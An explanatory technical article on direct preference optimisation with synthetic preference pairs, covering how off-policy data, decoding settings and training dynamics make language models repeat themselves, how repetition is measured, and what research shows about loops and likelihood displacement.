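# Direct preference optimisation on synthetic data: why it can make a model repeat itself, and what repetition penalties do about it

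## What is DPO, and what does it mean to train it on synthetic, off-policy pairs?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to score responses as people would, then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it also keeps two models in memory, while RLHF keeps four.

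Developers now often do without human labellers also, and have other language models write the responses, judge them, or both. This produces synthetic preference data cheaply. A model trained on such data can score well and still repeat itself, sometimes looping over one phrase until it reaches the length limit. A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of words already in the output while the model is generating text.

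### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input.

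A decoding method is the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature changes those probabilities by dividing the logits before the softmax. In the three-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token from 67% to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems add top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). With p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the third token in the example would be excluded.

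The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, a negative number that is closer to zero when the response is more likely.

Models first learn to predict the next token across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains them on prompts paired with good responses, solely to raise the log-probability of each response. DPO usually starts from a model fine-tuned this way and adds responses marked as bad, which the fine-tuning data doesn't include.

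### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to y. A frozen copy, the reference model, gives the same response the probability π_ref(y|x); it is normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. Let r(x, y) be a reward that measures how good the response is. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the objective of RLHF, which is to maximise

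average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the model being trained may produce less diverse outputs and collapse onto single high-reward answers. This narrowing of outputs to one or a few kinds of response is called mode collapse, so the objective behind DPO already includes a safeguard against it.

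The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. π* is the best possible model because the objective can be rewritten as −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*. β controls how strongly reward affects the probabilities. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to other responses, by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

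Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible text. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. It puts the probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that involves only the two language models:

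m = log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

loss = −log σ(β · m)

The margin m is the log-probability that the chosen response y⁺ has gained since the start of training, minus the log-probability that the rejected response y⁻ has gained. Some made-up figures show the arithmetic for one pair.

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, model in training | Gain |
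|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −38 | −3 |

The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. At the start of training, when the two models were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The loss would also be 0.47 if the chosen response had lost one unit of log-probability and the rejected response had lost six, because the formula uses only the difference between the two changes.

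### How developers make synthetic pairs

In the original outline of DPO, the starting model writes both responses and people say which is better. Synthetic data replaces the human judgements, and the responses often come from a source other than the starting model.

One method takes the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected response from a weaker one. No one compares the two texts, so the label follows from a ranking of the models, as *DCRM* (2025) notes. The stronger model need not be very strong. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter model was about as capable as the trained model or less so, yet the result matched training on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which had relied on the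 far more capable GPT-4o.

A second method samples several responses from one model and has a judge rank them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers drew four responses per prompt from their own fine-tuned model at temperature 1.0, had gpt-oss-120b score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) collected no human labels. It also drew four responses per prompt, at temperature 0.7, and ranked them by a composite of a judge model's scores, the language of the reasoning and the length of the text.

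When answers are definitely right or wrong, a rule can label them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a program to check the final answers in solutions to mathematics problems. They picked a correct solution at random as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response, and skipped any problem whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

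*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) pairs a stronger model with a weaker one to give a chatbot a persona, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. The researchers wrote a constitution for each of eleven personas, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in character with the constitution in its instructions, and these answers became the chosen responses. The student, a smaller model such as Llama 3.1 8B, answered the same prompts without those instructions, and its answers became the rejected responses. Both models sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The researchers then removed the constitution and the teacher's reasoning from the data, so that the student would learn to act in character without being told to.

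Each persona and student had about 6 million tokens of such data. The researchers set β to 0.1 and added a further KL penalty on each token to the DPO loss for stability. They also added the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.1, to improve generalisation. Because of these additions, their results may not hold for plain DPO.

A theorem indicates what plain DPO would do with pairs from two different writers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, suppose that the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution π_l. They prove that the loss is then lowest when π(y|x) is proportional to

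π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

In the teacher and student set-up, π_w is the teacher and π_l is the student. With β at 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that the teacher is twice as likely to write as the student has its weight multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The optimum therefore goes well beyond copying the teacher and exaggerates whatever separates it from the student. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and a finite set of pairs gives only partial information about the two distributions. Still, the formula does not distinguish differences the developer wanted from accidental ones, such as length or a favourite turn of phrase. Developers know that length is a danger, and the LLM-jp-4 team discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

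### Why a fixed dataset drifts away from the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the current version of that model, and off-policy if it came from an earlier version or another model. In *Open Character Training*, the teacher's answers are off-policy from the start, while the student's own answers are on-policy only at the first training step.

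Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two gaps in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The initial gap is between the model that wrote the pairs and the model about to train on them. The gradual gap opens during training, as each update changes what the model would write while the dataset stays the same. The made-up pair above shows the gradual gap. Its rejected response has lost three units of log-probability, so the model is now about twenty times less likely to produce it, yet the loss still pushes its probability down each time the pair comes up. Meanwhile, the model may have begun to write responses that appear in no pair, and the loss gives no direct feedback on those.

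When the pairs come from another model, developers can narrow the initial gap by first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, as Rafailov and colleagues advise. Guo and colleagues point out that the gradual gap opens regardless. The pipeline in *Thomson* (2026) falls between off-policy and on-policy training. Outside models compete to supply the chosen response, and the trained model's own answer serves as the rejected one if it ranks third or lower. *InCo-DPO* (2025) weighs the instability of off-policy data against a drawback of purely on-policy data, which is that the chosen responses can be no better than what the model already writes.

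The drift fairly clearly hurts quality. Guo and colleagues trained a model to summarise text and found that with DPO on a fixed dataset, performance began to fall sharply after about 3,500 steps, while a version with fresh responses at every step kept improving. That comparison also changed the source of the labels, which came from humans for the fixed dataset and from an AI for the fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues ran a cleaner test. Their fixed pairs came from the starting model, which removes the initial gap, and the same reward model ranked both the fixed and the fresh responses. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model judges answers to instructions, the starting model had a win rate of 27%. DPO on fixed pairs raised it to 53%, and DPO on fresh pairs to 83%. Neither study's scores measure whether the text became more repetitive.

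### Sampling the pairs afresh

The usual fix for drift is iterative DPO. The current model writes new responses to the prompts, a judge or a rule turns them into pairs, DPO trains on those pairs, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Online DPO runs this cycle at every update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each step: the model generates several responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and the worst form a pair, and one update follows. Many schedules between fixed and online training also seem to work. When Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the generating model only once every ten updates, the AlpacaEval win rate was 82%, almost the same as with a refresh at every update.

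When DPO is run in rounds, the reference model often changes too. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the KL penalty only limits how far the model moves in that round, so its total distance from the original model can keep growing.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used this scheme to train a model to read an internal state of a language model and reconstruct the text that had produced it. In each round, the model wrote eight candidate reconstructions per input. The researchers scored these by whether another model could answer questions about the original text from the reconstruction alone, and by whether names and numbers matched. They then built pairs from the scores and applied DPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds raised the score for conveying the gist of a text from 0.415 to 0.593 and the score for details from 0.500 to 0.624.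 But over the same rounds, the share of heavily repetitive outputs, in which at least half of the four-word runs were repeats, rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. With a larger model, Mistral Small 24B, it rose from 0.3% to 55.5%.

Longer outputs may account for part of the rise in repetition, since the Llama model's average reconstruction grew from 27 words to 49. The scoring may also have contributed, because it had no term for repetition, and a text that gives a name four times answers a question about that name as well as one that gives it once. Stale pairs are a less likely cause, because the model wrote new ones at the start of every round. The scores used to select the pairs rose as intended, but by the end more than a quarter of the Llama model's outputs consisted largely of repeats.

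## What counts as repetition, and why are language models prone to it?

The share of repeated four-word runs is only one measure of repetition, and a text that passes one test can fail another. The word "repetition" also refers to three different things.

The most visible kind of repetition occurs inside a single response. In the extreme case, called a repetition loop, the same span of text recurs until the output reaches its length limit. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) defines a cycle of length n as text in which every token from some point T onwards equals the token n places later (w_t = w_{t+n} for all t ≥ T). Loops also waste time. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a company system that used a language model to explain the code of financial software. A job that normally took about 28 minutes could take between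 40 and 160 minutes when the model looped.

Repetition across outputs is harder to notice. A chatbot might open every answer with "Great question!" without repeating itself within any answer, and a measure computed on one output at a time would not detect this.

Some repetition is correct. Tables reuse labels, programs reuse variable names, and an article about one person repeats that person's name. The tests in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) include prompts that call for refrains, fixed formatting or exact copying, because suppressing every repeat would damage those answers. A line can be right or wrong depending on how often it appears. In one of the loops that Wang and colleagues found, the model kept writing a diagram's closing statement, which a correct diagram also needs.

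### How researchers measure it

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. A common measure, rep-n, is the share of a text's n-grams that repeat an earlier one. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, write it for a text of L words as

rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (L − n + 1)

The sentence "The cat sat and the cat sat down" has eight words and therefore six 3-grams. Ignoring capitals, these are "the cat sat", "cat sat and", "sat and the", "and the cat", "the cat sat" and "cat sat down". Five of the six are distinct, so rep-3 is 1 − 5/6, or about 17%. No run of four words occurs twice, so rep-4 is zero.

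Distinct-n is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total, which is 5/6 for the 3-grams here. For a single text, it carries the same information as rep-n. If researchers pool the n-grams of many outputs, distinct-n falls both when individual outputs repeat themselves and when the outputs resemble one another. Self-BLEU measures resemblance between outputs by scoring how much the n-grams of each output overlap with those of all the others. A higher score means less variety.

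A loop rate is the share of outputs that contain a loop, so it depends on what counts as a loop. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) counts a phrase of at least two tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) requires the same 30-token sequence to appear at least 20 times. Weidmann and colleagues instead measure the suffix-extension rate, which is the share of generation steps at which the new token extends a word-for-word copy of an earlier passage.

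People repeat themselves too, so these figures should be compared with a human baseline. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared 100-word continuations of Wikipedia articles. Repeats made up 1.1% of the 4-grams in the human text, 44.2% in a model's text under greedy decoding, and 1.4% when the same model used top-p sampling. The sensible target is therefore about 1%, and a model that scored zero would probably be avoiding names and terms it ought to reuse.

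Overuse of a stock phrase can be measured by dividing its frequency in model text by its frequency in human text. If a phrase appears in 40 of 1,000 model answers and in 2 of 1,000 human answers to the same prompts, the model overuses it by a factor of 20. The ratio means little if the human text comes from a different genre.

### How length and decoding settings distort comparisons

Rep-4 depends on the length of the output. Suppose an output runs for 100 tokens without a repeat and then loops over a ten-token phrase. Its rep-4 is 44% if generation stops at 200 tokens and 89% if it stops at 1,000, although the fault is the same. Healthy text also accumulates repeats as it grows, since a longer answer has more chances to reuse a phrase.

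Short outputs can hide repetition. Beam search is a decoding method that tracks several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable. Holtzman and colleagues found that it looped less as the number of candidates rose, but largely because the outputs became shorter. The number of distinct 3-grams stayed constant and very low. To adjust for length, Pipis and colleagues lowered their threshold for counting a loop from 20 occurrences to 10 for models that write shorter answers, so their loop rates for the two groups are not directly comparable.

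Decoding settings matter even more. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each of several decoding methods. Top-k sampling, which appears in two rows below, draws each token only from the k most probable.

| Source of the text | Outputs ending in a loop | Self-BLEU |
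|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.44 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 1 | 0.78% | 0.39 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 0.35 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.32 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.22% | 0.28 |

Every row used the same model weights, so the differences in loop rate, from 0.2% to 74%, came from the decoding method alone. Comparing two models is therefore of little use unless both use the same settings. Unrestricted sampling had the lowest loop rate, but its passages were often incoherent, so a low loop rate does not guarantee good text.

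### Why the most probable text repeats

Holtzman and colleagues changed only the decoding method, so the table is experimental evidence that choosing the most probable token causes loops, at least in GPT-2. Human writing is less predictable to the model than the text this method produces. Perplexity, which measures unpredictability roughly as the number of equally likely options at each token, was 12.4 for the human passages and 1.5 for the greedy ones. The researchers conjecture that good writing keeps moving to less predictable words because people avoid stating the obvious, but they did not test this.

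The result also suggests how training could cause repetition even if the decoding settings stay the same. If training concentrates probability on a few continuations, ordinary sampling will pick the top token nearly every time, much as greedy decoding does.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, explain loops as cycles of high probability. They begin with a Markov model, which makes the simplifying assumption that the next word depends only on the current one. Suppose the model can cycle from "but" to "I" to "like" to "it" and back to "but". The chance of going round twice is 0.4% if each step has a probability of 0.5, but 43% if each has a probability of 0.9, because the probabilities of all eight steps are multiplied together.

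To cover all cycles at once, the researchers define an average repetition probability:

R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

B is the table of probabilities of moving from each word to each other word. The trace, tr(B^(2k)), adds up each word's probability of returning to itself after 2k steps, which is twice round a cycle of length k. The vocabulary has n words, and ζ is the share of entries in B that are above zero, so ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. R falls when more continuations are possible. Greedy decoding leaves exactly one, so ζn equals 1 and R can grow without limit. If every word has one fixed successor, the text must eventually reach a word it has already used and then repeat the same sequence, unless it first reaches the token that ends the output.

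Fu and colleagues also attribute repetition partly to high-inflow words, which have a high probability of following many other words. Later evidence counts against this. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) examined where loops end in 13 language models. In 12 of them, an endpoint ranked in the top tenth of the vocabulary for inflow. But common words tend to have high inflow, and after comparing the endpoints with tokens of similar frequency, the paper concludes that loops lead to common tokens, not to high-inflow tokens as such.

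### Each repeat makes the next more likely

In a Markov model, the tenth trip round a cycle is exactly as likely as the second. Real language models base each prediction on the whole text so far, and each repetition tends to make another more likely. Xu and colleagues tested this on a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They used three sets of 1,000 sentences, one from Wikipedia, one from books, and one made of random tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability it gave to each token at every repetition.

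Xu and colleagues tested whether repeating a sentence makes its tokens more probable. In the text "I love oranges. I love", for example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after the second "I love" with its probability after the first. In all three sets, a single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. With more repeats, the average probability rose almost without interruption, then levelled off near a ceiling. The same happened to the share of tokens that were both more probable than at first and the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would pick. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It occurred even with random strings, so the sentence does not have to make sense.

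The effect was strongest for sentences that had a high initial probability. The probability of sentences from Wikipedia and books rose faster than that of random strings and levelled off higher. When the researchers divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the more likely groups again reached higher values. Greedy decoding is so prone to loops because it writes the sentences that are most likely at the start, which are the ones repetition reinforces most.

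The researchers controlled the number of repeats, so the repeats caused the rise in probability. The finding about a sentence's initial probability is only a correlation, because they did not control that probability, and likelier sentences may differ from unlikely ones in other ways, such as using more common words. Xu and colleagues then developed DITTO, a training method that counters self-reinforcement.

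Mahaut and Franzon found the same rise in Pythia-1.4B. When they gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and used greedy decoding, it repeated itself in 82% of cases.

### Copying comes early in training

In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) investigated whether this tendency comes from the order in which a model learns. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and tracked its predictions. Early in training, the model's top choice at about 90% of positions was a token that had already appeared in the passage. It predicted new tokens more often only after further training.

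Developers often stop training when performance on unseen text stops improving. In this experiment that point came at about step 1,500, when the model still predicted far more repeats than the real text contained. Longer training brought the repetition rate closer to that of human text, but by then the model had memorised its 1,000 training passages and its output was incoherent. With so few passages, we can infer little about large models from the exact timing. Observing the order of learning also does not by itself prove that early copying causes later loops.

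A second experiment changed the training data and so tests causes more directly. Guan and Huang trained the same kind of model on three sets of 20,000 examples and measured how often greedy decoding ended in a loop:

| Training examples | Outputs with loops |
|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 60.4% |
| Thirty unrelated sentences in random order | 96.0% |
| Thirty unrelated sentences, with at most one token shared among any five neighbours | 1.7% |

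The last two rows are the most useful to compare. Neither set contained coherent passages, and the sets differed mainly in whether nearby sentences shared words. Removing that overlap almost eliminated the loops.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from data that varied naturally. They sorted each of five text collections by rep-2, the share of repeated word pairs, split it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their outputs contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training data. This is a correlation, and repetitive documents may also differ in subject or style, so the researchers also randomly hid repeated phrases from the model during training. The model could not rely on the hidden phrases to predict the next word, and repetition in its output fell substantially.

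Fine-tuning data also affects how much a model repeats itself. The base version of Llama 2 7B had a rep-2 of 48% under greedy decoding. Li and colleagues lowered this to 15% by fine-tuning the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. Fine-tuning it instead on instruction data built from Wikipedia, which had nearly twice Alpaca's rate of repeats, raised it to 54%. A model's fine-tuning data may therefore make it more or less prone to loops before DPO begins.

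### What happens inside the network

Researchers understand part of how language models copy earlier text. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two kinds of attention head continue a pattern. In the sequence A B C A B, one head stores at C the information that B came just before it. At the second B, another head, called an induction head, uses that information to find C and makes C more likely to be the next token.

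Models need induction heads for most of their in-context learning, which is the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), these heads appear abruptly early in training, and removing them eliminates most of this ability. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes loops as a runaway form of the same process. The removal experiments show that induction heads cause in-context learning, but not that they cause every loop.

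Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that arose after ordinary prompts with loops they induced by supplying a sentence twice, matching the cases so that both produced the same text. Some attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop, while others contributed to only one. In the spontaneous loops, the shared heads reached full strength only after about two cycles. This may mean that something else starts the loop and pattern copying then takes over. But the researchers estimated each head's contribution without switching any head off, so this evidence is correlational.

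*Repetition Neurons* (2024) identified individual units associated with repetition and activated them partway through texts that had not been repetitive. This caused repetition more often than activating randomly chosen units did, but the random units also caused a good deal of it, so disturbing a network in almost any way can apparently start a loop.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched three models for features that produced repetition when amplified. Features are recurring patterns of internal activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying all the features they found raised a score for repeated words from 0.25 to 0.66 on questions that ask for lists. Amplifying the same number of other features raised it only to 0.27.

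Yao and colleagues had selected the features by the same score, which explains much of that contrast. Suppressing the features is a better test, because the researchers did not select them for its effect. Suppression lowered the score on the list questions from 0.25 to 0.18. On ordinary factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove, the score fell only from 0.15 to 0.14. These features evidently contribute to repetition, but the experiment does not show how they become active when a loop begins on its own.

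### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became rarer as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Pipis and colleagues gave several of these models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer and no repetition penalty. All of them looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped 76% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family 37%. Scale does not remove the problem entirely, since Weidmann and colleagues found loops in 2026 in compressed versions of models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

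OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from synthetic solutions written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. A model can therefore loop far more than the model that wrote its training data, even without training on preference pairs. Pipis and colleagues infer that the student learned the teacher's behaviour imperfectly. The effect of difficulty fits this explanation, since the student looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. However, these comparisons between existing models and problems don't isolate the cause, and the student was also much smaller than its teacher.

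To test possible mechanisms, the researchers trained small models to find a path through a branching graph. Suppose the training examples take the correct branch 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell which of five branches is correct will give each one a probability of 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. The trained model behaved similarly, reaching the goal in only 5% of cases, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the branches, which made the correct one easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

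Repetition can also arise without a difficult step. The researchers trained a model on examples in which each attempt took one of the five branches at random and started again if the branch was wrong. The model learned the probabilities almost correctly, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same one or two branches. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with sampling.

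Results from the same task suggest where self-reinforcement may come from. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a pure loop, the model's behaviour at the start of a path barely changed. But once a loop had begun, the probability of continuing it rose towards 100%, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant. A few highly repetitive documents in a large training set might have the same effect on a language model, though nobody has shown this for the reasoning models themselves. The researchers later found an error in how they had trained the small models, retrained them, and reached the same main conclusions.

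Raising the temperature removed most loops from the real reasoning models, but the students' answers remained longer than their teacher's. The artificial task shows why: sampling let the model escape the loop, but it still gave too little probability to the correct branch. In a version of the first experiment whose training examples sometimes tried wrong branches, the model took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

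## What does DPO do to the probability of text that is not in its pairs?

A language model spreads a total probability of one over every possible response, and a preference pair contains only two of them. If both lose probability during training, other responses must gain it. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses in the pair, so it does not determine which others gain. Repetitive loops would become more likely if the gains went to tokens that the model already ranked first.

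### The upward and downward parts of an update

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive this direction as

w · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)], where w = β · σ(−β · m)

The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The first term of the update raises the log-probability of the chosen response y⁺, and the second lowers the log-probability of the rejected response y⁻ because it has a minus sign.

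Both parts have the same weight, w, which shrinks as the margin m grows. With β at 0.1, w is 0.05 at the start of training, 0.038 at a margin of 5 and 0.0007 at a margin of 50. The weight does not depend on how likely the rejected response is, so at the start of training, a rejected response that the model would almost never write has the same weight as one it would write often.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one without the weight w. They found that it could make the model degenerate, a loose term that covers both incoherent and repetitive text. A likely reason is that log-probabilities have no lower limit. Without w, training keeps lowering the rejected log-probability at full strength, and the objective keeps improving as it falls. In DPO, w evidently prevents the worst of this, but it approaches zero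 only gradually, so DPO may still cause a milder version.

### Four quantities that can rise

When researchers report that a likelihood rose during preference training, they may mean one of several quantities, including the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, the probability of the chosen response, and the model's confidence in its own top continuation. The DPO loss rewards only the margin, which can grow even while the probability of the chosen response falls. The model's confidence in its top continuation is the probability of whichever token it ranks first at each position, and that token may appear in neither response.

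Researchers also score finished outputs by the probability that a separate language model gives them. A high score can mean the text is fluent, but Xu and colleagues showed in their experiments on self-reinforcement that language models also give high probability to text that repeats. An output that loops may therefore score better than a good answer.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how far these quantities can diverge. They trained Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, on Anthropic-HH, a set of human judgements about chatbot answers.

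| Quantity | Average change under DPO, in units of log-probability |
|---|---|
| Margin | +14.45 |
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 |
| The model's own top choices | +5.85 |

The chosen responses became about 150,000 times less likely, even though the margin alone would suggest successful training. For a response of 100 tokens, this means that each token lost about 11% of its probability. Unrelated responses, which training was not meant to affect, lost slightly more than the rejected ones. Of the texts that Mouiche and Bahi tracked, only the model's own top choices became more likely.

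### When the chosen response loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive a condition for this fall. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

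‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

Here ‖g⁺‖ is the length of g⁺, and the dot product g⁺ · g⁻ is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen response. The second comes from lowering the probability of the rejected response, which also lowers the probability of other responses that depend on the parameters in a similar way. The second term can exceed the first only if the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the longer gradient.

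Jian and colleagues found that, in a small Qwen model, the log-probability of the chosen response rose slowly and then fell as this expression changed from positive to negative. Their remedy, stable preference optimisation, combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning and adds a penalty whenever the rejected response has the larger gradient norm. They report that this method gives more accurate reasoning than standard DPO.

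Likelihood displacement can occur even with short responses and small datasets. Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and used one token for each response. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
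|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None of note |

In the last row, the probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it went to answers with a different or even opposite meaning.

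This can happen because of how the model's output layer computes logits. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and has another list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its list and the hidden state. Training can therefore widen the gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" by moving the hidden state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

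Suppose, with made-up figures, that "No" is (1, 0.5), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). The hidden state then moves in the direction (−1, 1.5), and each token's logit changes by its dot product with this direction, which is −0.25 for "No", −3.5 for "Never" and +2.5 for "Yes". The logit of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained most. In this example the first number measures how negative an answer is, so moving away from "Never" means moving away from negative answers in general. Real training also changes the tokens' own numbers, which helps the chosen token.

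For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they add up the hidden states along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They selected groups of 512 pairs from two preference datasets at five levels of this score and trained models on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other barely predicted these changes. Length accounts for some of the score's success, because high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response.

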